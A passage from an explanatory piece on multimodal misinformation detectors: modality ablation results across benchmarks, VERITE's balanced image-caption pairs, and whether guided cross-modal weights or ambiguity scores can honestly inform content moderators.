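Results on newer benchmarks favor images more consistently. *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?* (Sharma and Patil, 2026) tested 675 combinations of encoders, fusion methods, classifiers and datasets, then removed each modality in turn. The table shows the average loss of precision in percentage points. Precision is the share of posts given a label that truly have it, averaged here over the labels.

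| Benchmark | Text removed | Image removed |
|---|---|---|
| MMFakeBench | 6.6 | 9.6 |
| MiRAGeNews | 6.5 | 21.7 |
| VLDBench | 1.4 | 9.0 |

MiRAGeNews consists of AI-generated news, so traces of the image generator may reveal many of the fakes. VLDBench pairs images with articles, but Sharma and Patil passed at most 64 tokens of text to the encoders, so their results probably understate what a full article could contribute. Within a dataset, changing the image encoder altered precision by an average of 7.5 points, compared with 2.0 for the text encoder.

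A rule that always gives text and image the same weight can't reflect any of these imbalances. The datasets also affect what CAFE's score measures, since its variational encoders learn only from the classification loss. If the text is nearly enough to classify most posts, that loss does little to make the score track conflicts between text and image.

*VERITE* (2023) introduced a benchmark designed to avoid this weakness. On COSMOS, an earlier benchmark for out-of-context images, a unimodal model could beat its multimodal counterparts. VERITE uses "modality balancing", in which the same image appears with a true and a false caption, and the same caption appears with the right image and an out-of-context one. A classifier that sees only the repeated image or only the repeated caption can't distinguish the true pair from the false one. No unimodal model beat its multimodal counterpart on the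 balanced benchmark. When the researchers removed the balancing, some of the bias returned in a model trained on Fakeddit, a large dataset of Reddit posts.

Balanced pairs would also make a good test of the ambiguity score. The caption stays the same when an out-of-context image replaces the right one, so a score that measures mismatch should rise. If the score fell or stayed the same on many such pairs, a moderator would have no reason to treat it as a warning that the image is out of context.

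### The case for a stated rule

Guidance does supply the reason for the weights that Wang and colleagues had found missing: the cross-modal feature should get more weight when the text and picture diverge. That could help a reader even if the rule didn't cause the decision. A moderator who sees a high cross-modal weight on the cremation post has a reason to compare the photograph with the story and may notice the smiling face within seconds. The clash is real even if the classifier classified the post from the word "cremated" alone.

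A stated rule also helps developers, who can compare COOLANT's weights with the targets and look for posts where the two differ most. Those differences may show where training on the labels moved the weights away from the rule, or where the weighting module lacked the information to follow it. Developers can't make this comparison with an unguided module, because it has no targets.

This defence depends on the score tracking mismatch, which remains untested, but it doesn't require the weights to measure contributions. It doesn't really need the weights at all, because a developer could show the moderator the ambiguity score itself, or a CLIP similarity, with a note that the text and picture may not belong together. In COOLANT, the weights only approximate the ambiguity score, because the classification loss also changes them.

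The wording on the moderator's screen would then matter a lot. A moderator can check "The picture may not match the text" by looking at the post, but has no way to check "The detector flagged this post because the picture doesn't match the text", which is a claim about the detector. A user study could measure whether the score helps moderators find real clashes, and whether they then believe that every clash they find was the reason for the verdict.
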